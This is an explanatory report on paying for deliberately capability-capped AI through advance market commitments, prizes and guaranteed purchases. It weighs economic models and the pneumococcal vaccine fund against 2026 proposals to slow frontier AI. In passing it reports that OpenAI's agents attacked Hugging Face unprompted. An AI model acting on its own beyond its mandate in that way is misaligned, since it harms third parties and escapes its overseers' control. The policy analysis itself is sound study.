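# Paying for deliberately limited AI: can buyers steer research away from the frontier?

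## What would it mean to pay for AI that is deliberately limited?

Governments and charities sometimes promise to pay for a product before it exists, hoping that firms will do the research needed to make it. A buyer could make the same kind of promise for artificial intelligence but pay only for capped systems, which their makers deliberately keep below a stated level of capability. The buyer would hope that laboratories move staff and computers from building ever stronger models to building capped systems.

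A health ministry might promise to buy an AI model for medical coding, which means turning doctors' notes into the standard codes that insurers use for payment, if the model meets two conditions. It must agree with expert coders on at least, say, 97 percent of a hidden sample of records, which is the quality floor. It must also score below a fixed mark on tests of wider abilities, such as writing software unaided or planning laboratory work, which is the capability ceiling. A contract for a school mathematics tutor could set the same kinds of conditions. Public buyers routinely set quality floors, but a capability ceiling is unusual because it requires them to reject a model for being too capable.

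### Who carries the risk, and when the money moves

Most public support for research is push funding, in which the funder pays for the work before it produces a result, usually through grants, and loses the money if the work fails. With a pull incentive, the funder promises to pay for a specified result and pays only when it is delivered, so the developer has to finance the research and loses that money if the research fails.

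One pull incentive is an advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a future product that meets a specification, on agreed terms, until a fund runs out. Suppose the ministry has $200 million to promise. It could add $2 to whatever hospitals pay for each coded record, for up to 100 million records, paying as hospitals place orders. The ministry keeps its $200 million if no developer meets the specification, or if one does but hospitals don't want the product. The developer therefore carries both the technical risk and the risk of weak demand. Donors used an AMC to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

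An inducement prize is a reward, announced beforehand, for the first or best solution to a stated problem. Here the ministry would pay the $200 million once a model passed the test, even if no hospital ever used it. The ministry would therefore bear the risk that nobody wants the winning model. Developers would still bear the risk of failing to build a model that passes, or of building a good one that comes second and earns nothing. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that prizes suit problems where the funder can state a clear goal but cannot tell which team or approach to back.

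With a guaranteed purchase, the ministry contracts to buy a fixed quantity regardless of other demand. It would owe $2 for each of 100 million records even if hospitals went on using human coders. The developer still has to deliver a working model, but the ministry bears all the risk of weak demand. A firm can probably borrow more easily against such a contract than against an AMC or the chance of a prize.

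### What the ceiling could limit

One option is to confine the system to a single domain. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and did nothing else. Narrow systems can also need little computation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Medical coding fits this pattern less well, because reading a doctor's notes takes a broad command of language, which developers usually get by specialising a general model. Narrow systems are also not always safe. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it did nothing but virology and never acted on its own.

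A buyer could instead ask for lower capability across the board. The easiest thing to measure is compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model). Aguirre proposes legal caps of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total behind any model's output and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second while it runs. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, because better methods achieve more with the same compute. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years, the same amount of training compute would achieve what once took nearly sixteen times as much (2.5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 15.6). A contract that capped only compute would let capability keep rising, so the buyer would have to test what the model can do.

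The last option is to remove specific dangerous abilities and leave the rest alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a related approach for safety commitments, in which a company or regulator picks one "tripwire" ability, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and requires extra protection once a model has it. Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this is a problem for buyers because the model still has the ability, and according to the same paper, anyone who holds its weights (the numbers that make it work) may be able to undo the training. This kind of limit also does little to steer research, since the strongest model in the world could meet it once its developer had removed its virology skills.

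All of these ceilings apply to a product, and a firm can sell a product much weaker than its best model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Federation of American Scientists recounts in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) that by May the company had limited the model's release on the ground that it was too powerful for the general public. Customers bought weaker models while the stronger one already worked. A capped system may even depend on a stronger one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and Aguirre notes that the high cost of running big models already pushes firms to do this. The ministry's coding model could be a by-product of its supplier's most advanced system. To limit the firm, the contract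 would need a further clause about what the seller may train, and a way to check it.

### Why a buyer might want less

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, makes the fullest case for limited systems. Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Aguirre argues that combining all three creates the worst dangers, because people could neither predict nor reliably control such a system. A system that lacks one of these properties, which Aguirre calls "Tool AI", can still be very useful. Examples include a capable adviser that answers questions but never acts, and a general assistant of modest ability. On this view, medicine needs better tools for existing biologists.

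Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". The argument for waiting is that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This is a good argument for civilisation as a whole, but a weaker one for patients who will die in the meantime. Aguirre also warns in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, so a very capable general adviser may be easy to turn into an agent.

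Aguirre's essay relies on law to steer developers. It calls for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, on systems that combine all three properties. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability. Hard caps on compute would serve as a backstop. Aguirre expects firms to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised, and that may well be right when the law rules out larger ones. A promise to buy capped systems would have to produce the same shift while larger systems remained legal and profitable.

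### The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them, and he set out a plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. The plan would put outside evaluators in each company, have firms in democracies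 agree on limits, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, recommends a far longer delay. It proposes that the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive in the paper's scenario, to 2040.

Both plans work through rules and agreements, and neither depends on customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington policy group, comes closer to steering by payment. Its 2026 report on automated AI research proposes specifying in advance which activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a firm crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that work into safety research, new applications such as AlphaFold, or inference (running finished models for users). In a version of the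 proposal for a wider audience, Fist and colleagues add that any such plan should keep the companies commercially viable.

Buying capped systems could be one incentive of this kind, since it would raise the return on applied work. But the Institute for Progress would reward firms for moving resources out of the riskiest research, while an ordinary purchase contract pays whichever firm delivers the product, whatever else that firm is doing.

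### The case against slowing down

Amodei (2026) shares one objection with many critics of a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. According to the September essay, AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The Institute for Progress likewise warns that a slowdown might sacrifice benefits such as faster growth, new technologies and new cures, but argues that paced research could still improve models much faster than today.

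Delaying a model can give rivals time to catch up. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks very substantial when the leading US firms are rarely more than a few months apart. Fist and colleagues put Chinese models about eight months behind the frontier. If every leading US firm waited six weeks and Chinese firms did not, the US firms would lose about a sixth of that lead.

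Others think such steps are far too small. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research, the work meant to produce stronger models, for the first 14 days after training it. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sane choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day pledge to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

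An Axios headline describes the underlying problem: *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses out. A purchase contract could in principle make up that loss for a lab that signs, but it would have no effect on a rival that declines.

### Does anyone buy capped AI today?

As of December 2026, no government, charity or company appears to have offered to buy AI systems on condition that they stay under a capability ceiling, though a small contract of this sort could exist unnoticed.

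The closest existing schemes and proposals all lack a cap on capability. In November 2025 the British government promised £100 million in guaranteed payments for AI inference chips from British startups, modelled on its advance purchases of COVID vaccines. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025) report in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* that the chips must meet set performance standards, so a better chip qualifies more easily. Fist and colleagues recommend prizes for tools that verify how a data centre is using its chips, and advance purchases of broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. They also suggest that a US government centre contract directly with frontier companies for safety work, for example by subsidising compute for alignment teams. None of their 23 recommendations is a promise to buy a weaker model.

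Calls for better public purchasing of AI are common, and they focus on quality and value. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the US government's auditor, urges federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from past AI purchases. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026) describes planned tools to help governments of poorer countries buy and encourage higher-quality AI. Governments already spend some money on AI that they could redirect. The UK awarded 521 public AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's spending, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026). The average contract was about £2.2 million, far less than a single large commitment that could shape a laboratory's plans.

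### The test of success

A scheme to buy deliberately limited AI steers research only if less frontier work is done than would have been done without the scheme. A scheme could easily fail this test and still look successful, because hospitals could be using the capped products and the ministry could be getting good value while the laboratories trained their next frontier models on schedule. Comparing frontier work with the previous year's level isn't enough, because it has been growing so fast that its growth could slow considerably and the total would still be higher at the end of the year.

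Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 80 for capability research. If it wins the coding contract and rents 10 more units to build the product, research stays at 80 units, which economists would call addition. If it takes the 10 units from research instead, the contract has caused displacement, which is what the buyer wanted. The laboratory might also spend the profits on more chips and raise its research compute to 85 units, in which case the buyer has paid to speed up frontier research.

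The count has to cover the whole industry, because if one laboratory gives up 10 units and a competitor rents them for its own frontier run, the total going to frontier research is unchanged. A contract with a small startup that does no frontier research doesn't reduce that total either, unless the startup hires people or uses chips that a frontier laboratory would otherwise have had.

The amount of frontier work can fall, at least for a while. Anthropic's six-week postponement is one example. Axios reports another: Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Security and alignment worries caused both delays, and no buyer paid for either.

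## Why does a promise to buy change research, and does the logic hold for a capped product?

Economists first proposed advance market commitments for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to pay for a new product. A firm thinking of developing such a vaccine worries that it may find too few paying customers, and that if it succeeds, the governments and aid agencies that buy the vaccine may push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) gave the first formal analysis of how a promise to buy can address both problems. All three had helped design the commitment for pneumococcal vaccines.

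### How bargaining discourages investment

Their model has a firm, a poor country and a donor that buys vaccines on the country's behalf. The firm builds a factory first and bargains with the donor afterwards. If the talks fail, the factory earns nothing, so the firm can't insist on a price that covers the cost of building it. The two sides split the gains from trade, which are the value of the doses to the donor minus the running cost of making them. The split ignores the cost of the factory because the firm has already spent that money. The firm foresees this and builds a smaller factory or none, which economists call the hold-up problem.

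Let P(Q) be the most the donor would pay for one more dose when it already gets Q million a year. Let c be the running cost of a dose, and k the yearly cost of having the capacity to make it. If one organisation both owned the factory and paid for the vaccine, it would expand until one more dose was worth exactly what it cost:

P(Q) = c + k

A separate firm pays all of k but keeps only a share b of the gain, P(Q) − c. It stops expanding when b × (P(Q) − c) = k, which rearranges to:

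P(Q) = c + k/b

As an invented example, suppose P(Q) is 10 − Q dollars, running costs are $1 a dose, capacity costs $3 a dose and the firm wins half the gains (b = ½). A single owner would build capacity for 6 million doses a year, because 10 − 6 = 1 + 3. The separate firm builds for only 3 million, because it keeps half the gains and so needs $6 a dose above running costs to recover the $3 (10 − 3 = 1 + 6). It would build nothing if it had no bargaining power (b = 0), and would build for the full 6 million if it had all of it (b = 1).

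Suppose the donor promises, before the firm builds, to add a subsidy of s dollars to every dose for as long as sales continue. The firm's condition becomes P(Q) = c + k/b − s, and a subsidy of $1 raises capacity from 3 million doses to 4 million. This works only if the donor locks the money away. If the donor could spend unused money on something else, each dollar of subsidy would be one more dollar to bargain over, and the firm would have no new reason to invest.

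### Paying for capacity and paying for research

Donors rarely promise to pay forever, and Kremer and colleagues found that a fund of fixed size gives a sole supplier no reason to build a bigger factory. A bigger factory would let the firm collect the fund sooner, but unspent money earns interest, so the fund adds the same amount to the firm's profit either way. Competition between suppliers doesn't help if they would have used all their capacity anyway.

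This was a practical problem for the pneumococcal commitment, because suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials and the main task was to get firms to build production capacity. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's shorter paper *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) describes the solution. A firm that committed to supply X million of the 200 million doses needed each year could claim X/200 of the $1.5 billion fund, which rewarded firms for building more capacity.

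In the invented example, with interest at 5 percent, the donor's best contract of this kind requires an $80 million fund and yields 4 million doses a year. The donor does better with an all-or-nothing contract, which pays only if the firm supplies the full 6 million doses. A $90 million fund is enough for the firm to accept it. The US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, resembled this design.

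When a product is technologically distant, meaning it still needs a lot of research, the firm must first decide whether to start at all, and that decision depends more on the size of the fund than on how it pays out. Without a subsidy, the firm in the example earns $2.25 million a year after paying for its factory, an income worth $45 million at 5 percent interest. If the research costs $70 million, the firm won't start. The firm bargains with the donor over any fund and keeps half, so a $50 million fund adds $25 million to its expected earnings, just enough to cover the gap. If the vaccine already existed, the same fixed fund would add no capacity.

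A firm close to production knows its costs much better than the buyer does, so the buyer may have to overpay to be sure the firm takes part. Years earlier, perhaps neither side knows what production will cost. Kremer and colleagues show that a product that is still years from production can therefore cost the buyer less than one that is close, even though the buyer must also pay for research.

The health ministry's medical coding model looks like a close product, since a supplier might only need to specialise or distil a model it already has. Little research would then be needed, so most of the ministry's money would pay for running the model.

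Hold-up is also a weaker problem for capped AI than for vaccines, because chips that serve hospitals can later serve banks, while a vaccine factory may have no other use. In the vaccine model, a per-dose subsidy brings the donor no benefit when the sunk investment is small enough or the seller already has most of the bargaining power. A supplier of capped AI would still spend some money it couldn't recover elsewhere, for example on collecting expert-coded records, connecting the model to hospital software and proving that it stays below the ceiling.

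A buyer who wants to keep researchers occupied should therefore choose a product well beyond current technology, such as a medical adviser that makes far fewer mistakes than any current model but stays weak at everything else. But nobody yet knows which abilities such a system would need, so the buyer might set the cap too low for anyone to build it or too high to limit anything.

### What the co-payment tests

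Any specification written years ahead will miss some ways a product can pass and still be useless, and the donor is badly placed to catch them. If the donor can reject products freely, firms will fear that it will reject good ones to force the price down. If it can't, and the money sits in a locked fund, the donor and the firm both gain by approving a worthless vaccine and splitting the money.

Kremer and colleagues therefore let the country that will use the vaccine decide whether it is worth buying. The country must pay a small part of the price, and the fund pays the subsidy only when it does. Since the country gets no share of the fund, it won't pay even a few cents for something useless. This co-payment, which they call a "kill switch", was $0.20 a dose in the pneumococcal scheme. The online appendix to *Advance Market Commitments* adds that the test matters more for products that are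 far from ready, because the need for them may disappear. If genetic modification wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, for example, even an excellent malaria vaccine would be worthless.

Hospitals could play the same part for capped AI by paying some of the price of each coded record. They would soon drop a model that passed the ministry's hidden test but failed on real notes. But they would have no reason to drop a model that exceeded the ceiling, because a hospital loses nothing when its software is too capable.

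The co-payment may even discourage firms from developing a capped model. Suppose a firm delivers one in three years, and by then an uncapped model codes records more accurately for the same price. Hospitals will buy the uncapped one, and the firm will earn nothing despite having met every condition. A firm that foresees this will hold back from investing, much as a vaccine maker does when it foresees a price cut. The ministry could raise the subsidy until the capped model was clearly the better bargain. It could also pay the whole price itself, but then it would no longer find out whether anyone wants the product.

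### Drawing effort from work that already pays

Donors use a vaccine commitment to create a market that doesn't yet exist, and they don't mind if the firms that accept it keep developing heart drugs as before. Buyers of capped AI also want firms to do less frontier research, which already attracts money. The vaccine model doesn't include a second line of research, so it can't predict whether a commitment to buy capped AI would have that effect.

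The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a laboratory uses x units of compute for frontier work, which earns 100√x, and y units for capped work, which earns S√y. The square roots mean that returns diminish, so four times the compute brings in only twice the income. A higher S means that buyers pay more generously for capped systems.

An extra unit of compute adds about 50/√x to frontier income and S/(2√y) to capped income. If the laboratory is limited to 1 unit, it divides that unit so that the two amounts are equal, which gives x = 1/(1 + (S/100)²). If it can buy as much compute as it likes at 50 a unit, it adds compute to each line of work until an extra unit earns 50. Frontier work reaches that point at x = 1, whatever the value of S.

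| Payment for capped work (S) | Compute fixed at 1 unit | Compute for sale at 50 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| 50 | x = 0.8, y = 0.2 | x = 1, y = 0.25 |
| 100 | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | x = 1, y = 1 |

If a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute, whatever it gives to capped work comes out of frontier work. If it can buy more compute, the contract adds capped work without reducing frontier work. The laboratory was already doing all the frontier work that was worth its cost, and the contract changes neither the income from that work nor the price of a chip.

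A whole industry probably falls between these two cases, because heavy buying raises the price of compute. If the price were 50 times the total amount in use, raising S from 0 to 100 would cut x from 1 to about 0.63 and increase total compute from 1 unit to about 1.26. Experienced researchers may be harder to add than chips, so a contract that needed them could displace more frontier work than one that needed only chips.

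A shortage of cash can make the outcome worse for the buyer, because the laboratory may spend its profit from capped sales on frontier work. Keep the price of compute at 50, but suppose the laboratory can raise only 32 for frontier work, which limits x to 0.64. It would like to reach x = 1, since more compute would still earn more than it costs. If it then makes a profit of 10 on capped sales, it can buy another 0.2 units, raising x to 0.84. A laboratory with rich investors would already be at x = 1, so the profit would not change x.

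Capped work can also make frontier work more productive, for example if hospital records coded by experts are good training data for the next general model. Suppose this spillover raises frontier income from 100√x to 110√x. If the laboratory can buy compute at 50 per unit, it now expands frontier work until x reaches 1.21, so a 10 percent gain in productivity raises frontier compute by 21 percent. If compute were fixed, the same spillover would only weaken the displacement, and a payment of S = 100 would cut x to about 0.55 instead of 0.5.

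What the buyer gets therefore depends on how scarce the inputs shared by capped and frontier work are, whether the laboratory can already finance all the frontier work it wants, and how much capped work helps frontier work. The size of the payment matters too, but if a payment only adds capped work, raising it won't draw resources away from the frontier. When compute is freely for sale, for example, doubling S quadruples the compute used for capped work and takes none from frontier work.

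The illustration also assumes that returns to frontier work diminish smoothly. If the leading laboratory expects to win most of the market, it might lose the lead and nearly all its income by diverting a fifth of its compute from frontier work. Then, even with fixed compute, a payment for capped work might not change how the laboratory uses its compute unless it was large enough to persuade the laboratory to stop competing for the lead.

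### Why a bigger reward may attract the wrong product

The illustration treats capped work as a single activity, but the buyer and the firms would both be choosing among many possible products. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) models firms that each divide one unit of effort between a hard, valuable project and an easier, less valuable one.

In the model's example, a vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first and 5 if a treatment already exists. The treatment is worth 6 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. Society therefore gains 13 (10 + 3) when the vaccine comes first and 11 (6 + 5) when the treatment does. Larger rewards for both attract more firms, which lowers each firm's chance of winning anything after the first discovery, so firms race towards whatever they can finish soonest. If rewards rise enough in this model, at least some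 firms will work on the treatment instead of the vaccine, even though there are more firms in total.

A promise to pay for any capped system that passes a simple test would probably have the same weakness, because the quickest way to pass might be to distil an existing frontier model. As one remedy, Bryan and colleagues suggest purchase commitments that base payment on a product's value as judged beforehand, so that the slower project keeps its reward even if a quick substitute arrives first. A buyer of capped AI could likewise pay much more for products that need original research, but would have to judge in advance which ones do.

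### Subsidise the safer line or charge for the riskier one?

A government could also make frontier work more expensive. In the illustration, where compute sells at 50, a charge of about 21 on each unit of frontier compute cuts x from 1 to 0.5. No payment for capped work, however large, has this effect, because it doesn't change the cost of a unit of frontier work.

Energy economists have studied the same choice between supporting a clean product and taxing a dirty one. In *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies*, Casey, Jeon and Traeger found that paying for clean energy reduces emissions only if extra clean energy makes dirty energy less valuable at the margin. The subsidy draws users away from dirty energy, but it also makes energy cheaper overall, so people use more of it. Under some common assumptions, emissions end up higher than with no policy. When users can switch more easily,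 the tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act reduce emissions modestly, but a tax on dirty energy still does much better.

This result suggests that a purchase scheme could succeed if capped products took customers from frontier ones, a possibility the small model left out. If hospitals would otherwise have used a frontier model for coding, its owner loses those sales. Suppose this lowers frontier income from 100√x to 90√x. With compute for sale at 50, x then falls to 0.81. A buyer hoping for this effect should choose tasks for which customers already pay for frontier models, rather than tasks nobody has yet automated.

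Customers may take time to switch. Casey, Gao and Kruse-Andersen (2026), in *Some Macroeconomic Evidence on Substitution*, estimated from US data that clean and dirty energy are much harder to substitute for each other in the short run than in the long run. Software customers can probably switch faster than power companies, which would help a capped product win users but also let them leave quickly.

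Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has directly studied how charges affect research, with AI in mind. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies and a fixed number of scientists, so a scientist who starts working on one must leave the other. Each technology may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it. Without regulation, neither users nor scientists take the harm into account.

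Gans found that charging each technology's provider an amount equal to the harm expected from the technology's use can correct both problems. Fewer customers choose the riskier technology, so it earns less, and scientists move to the other one without the regulator having to tell them what to work on. The result depends on a technical assumption about how research effort turns into discoveries, which rules out a separate tendency for too many scientists to pursue the leading line of research.

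Gans also ranked four policies for a technology already known to be harmful. A ban on research does worst, because people keep using the existing version, and a ban on use does better. A charge does at least as well as a ban on use, because the technology can still improve until its benefits exceed its harm. Making firms pay for harm after it occurs does at least as well as the charge, because it also makes them careful about technologies whose dangers are still unknown.

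Putting more scientists on a harmful technology can make sense if improvement would make its benefits exceed its harm. Gans calls this doubling down, and it is an awkward implication for anyone who wants to slow the frontier. Suppose the present version is worth 1, the next would be worth 2, and either does harm of 1.5, so only the next version would be worth using. The argument depends on harm staying constant as the technology improves. People who want capped AI usually believe that the danger grows with capability, and when Gans lets harm grow in proportion to quality, this reason for adding scientists disappears. If the harm exceeds the value of even the improved version, the case for prohibition becomes stronger.

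In this model, harm also comes only from customers' use. But a frontier system can do damage that no customer asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, and a charge on sales would do little to discourage a laboratory from running such a system internally. A charge on the compute used for frontier training would target this danger more directly. Liability has a different limit, because a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the firm could pay for.

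Gans doesn't analyse a subsidy for the safer technology. If the number of scientists is fixed, such a subsidy should also draw some of them away from the less safe technology, as it does in the fixed-compute version of the small model. It wouldn't have that effect if the safer line could hire new people instead.

Only governments can impose charges, but a charity or a foreign health ministry can offer to buy something. A buyer can imitate a charge by making its payment depend on how much frontier work the seller does. In the illustration with compute for sale, a laboratory that cuts x from 1 to 0.5 loses about 29 in income and saves 25 in compute. A payment of 5 would more than cover the difference, but the buyer would need to be able to check that the laboratory had made the cut. Paying 100 for capped systems without requiring a cut leaves x at 1.

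Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, give a more general reason for such conditions. They found that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes that reward only the finished invention may not do this. An ordinary purchase contract has the same fault, because it pays for the capped model regardless of whether the seller trained a frontier model or gave one up.

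The price of 5 is almost certainly too low for a real laboratory, because it comes from a model in which the last half-unit of frontier compute earns barely more than it costs. A firm that feared losing its lead would ask for far more. The payment also would not stop a rival from buying the freed compute.

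## What did purchase commitments for vaccines, antibiotics and carbon removal achieve?

Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation launched the first advance market commitment in 2009, a $1.5 billion pledge to buy vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization had estimated in 2007 that the bacterium, which causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme until it ended in 2020. Supporters credit the scheme with getting vaccines to children years sooner, while critics think it mostly enriched two companies that had already done the research.

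### How the pneumococcal fund worked

Each participating firm contracted to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the receiving countries paid that price. The fund added another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the firm received $7 for each of those. The $1.5 billion came to $0.75 for each dose that donors expected the 73 eligible countries to need over ten years.

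Kremer and colleagues write that Gavi's first request, in 2010, was for 60 million doses a year, and that GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply half. Both expanded their supply as Gavi asked for more. By 2014, according to Market Bookshelf's *Advanced Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, the two had contracts to supply 1.46 billion doses through 2024 and a claim on $1.095 billion of the fund.

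Neither company needed the fund to invent its vaccine. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, attributes its absence from poor countries to its high price. That vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries, but vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials.

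A third supplier joined a decade later. The Serum Institute of India began work on a cheaper vaccine in 2008 with PATH, a global health nonprofit, and some funding from the Gates Foundation. The vaccine qualified for the fund in 2019. In June 2020, Serum agreed to sell it for $2 a dose, 43 percent below the scheme's opening price, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). Gavi awarded the company $75 million, or 5 percent of the fund. Two days after Serum signed, the donors moved all the remaining money to a new fund for Covid-19, as Usher reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (2020).

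### Did vaccines reach children sooner?

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine and receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. In 2018, nearly half the children in Gavi's countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher, but India, by far the largest country in the scheme, didn't start until 2017, and then in only five states.

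Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. That figure would measure the fund's own effect only if none of those children could have had the vaccine without it. The economists write that "we lack a valid counterfactual", because nobody knows when the vaccines would have reached poor countries, or at what price, if donors had bought them in the usual way.

To better isolate the fund's effect, the economists compared pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccine over roughly the same period but without an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's launch, the economists divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. This ratio approached one almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that if it had risen only as fast as it did for rotavirus vaccine, 67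 million fewer babies would have received pneumococcal vaccine. That would have meant a loss of more than 12 million years of healthy life, assuming three doses per baby and 0.063 healthy years saved per dose.

This comparison is weak evidence that the AMC caused the difference, because the two vaccines differed in more than how donors paid for them. The WHO had recommended pneumococcal vaccine before the AMC began, and separate programmes helped countries prepare for it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* mentions both and concludes that the results can't be credited to the AMC alone. A later, final evaluation for Gavi adds that demand might have been high anyway, given how many children the disease killed. The ratio can also mislead, because it rises when Gavi's countries speed up or when the rest of the world is slow.

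Rotavirus does not seem to have been chosen to favour the AMC, though. Coverage of the other plausible comparison vaccines was lower, so most of them would have made the AMC look better. The final evaluation compared pneumococcal vaccine with three others and concluded that the AMC probably raised coverage. The figure of 12 million healthy years is less reliable, because it uses an old estimate of the harm from pneumococcus, and that harm had been falling per person in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. On the other hand, the calculation takes the vaccine's arrival date as given, so it would miss any benefit from getting the vaccine earlier.

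Kremer and colleagues argue that the scheme was a good bet despite the uncertainty. At the opening prices, vaccination saved a year of healthy life for about $83, so even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the fund. This reasoning applies poorly to capped AI, because a fund for it could end up paying for more frontier research, whereas the vaccine fund might have wasted money but was unlikely to leave fewer children vaccinated. For capped AI, a small chance of success has to be weighed against some chance of making things worse.

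### Did the donors pay too much?

Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund. MSF regards most of this as a subsidy for products the companies already sold elsewhere. A company that delivered every contracted dose at the opening prices would have received an average of about $4.25 a dose, more than twice what Serum later charged. MSF also complains that manufacturers did not disclose their costs and that the team setting the price had too little information and expertise to bargain well.

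*Advanced Market Commitments* (Navarro, 2019) summarises similar points that other critics had made earlier. Wilson argued in 2010 that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, could have bought the same vaccines for less through its normal purchasing. Donald Light, a sociologist who studies the drug industry, called the scheme an advance *purchase* commitment, because it bought existing products and did nothing about the need for new research. He also thought the long-run price of $3.50 was too high for Gavi to sustain once it had agreed to cover most of the cost for poor countries.

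The philosopher Jorn Sonderholm objected to the design because, if several approved vaccines compete, a government may choose a medically inferior one for reasons such as cultural norms, and the fund will pay for it. This is a problem for the co-payment, which works as a test only if the country that pays cares about quality. Sonderholm also thought the original proposal, like a prize, might give nearly everything to one winner.

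Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to offer a price high enough for firms to take part, which may be well above the cost of making a dose. A firm might fear, for example, that a low price for Gavi would lead richer customers to demand discounts. At the time, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137 a dose, and lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more. Refusal would also have done great harm, since children would have gone without the vaccine.

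Kremer and colleagues calculated how much risk of refusal donors should accept to pay $2 instead of $3.50. The case for paying the higher price depends on what else the money could do. If the savings would go to health programmes that save a healthy year for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries, donors should try the lower price only if the chance of refusal is below about 1.5 percent. If they could save a healthy year elsewhere for $150, they should accept a risk of up to about 25 percent. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have joined for less, because both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

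A buyer of capped AI would have less reason to be generous. If a laboratory refuses a low offer for a medical coding model, hospitals can keep using human coders or buy another model, and nobody loses a life-saving product. Overpaying also gives the laboratory extra profit that it may spend on frontier work.

### More factories, but little new research

The fund's main aim was to expand production, which is a fair defence against the charge that it produced little research. The final evaluation found that it did expand production, especially between 2010 and about 2015, by making manufacturers more confident that they would have customers.

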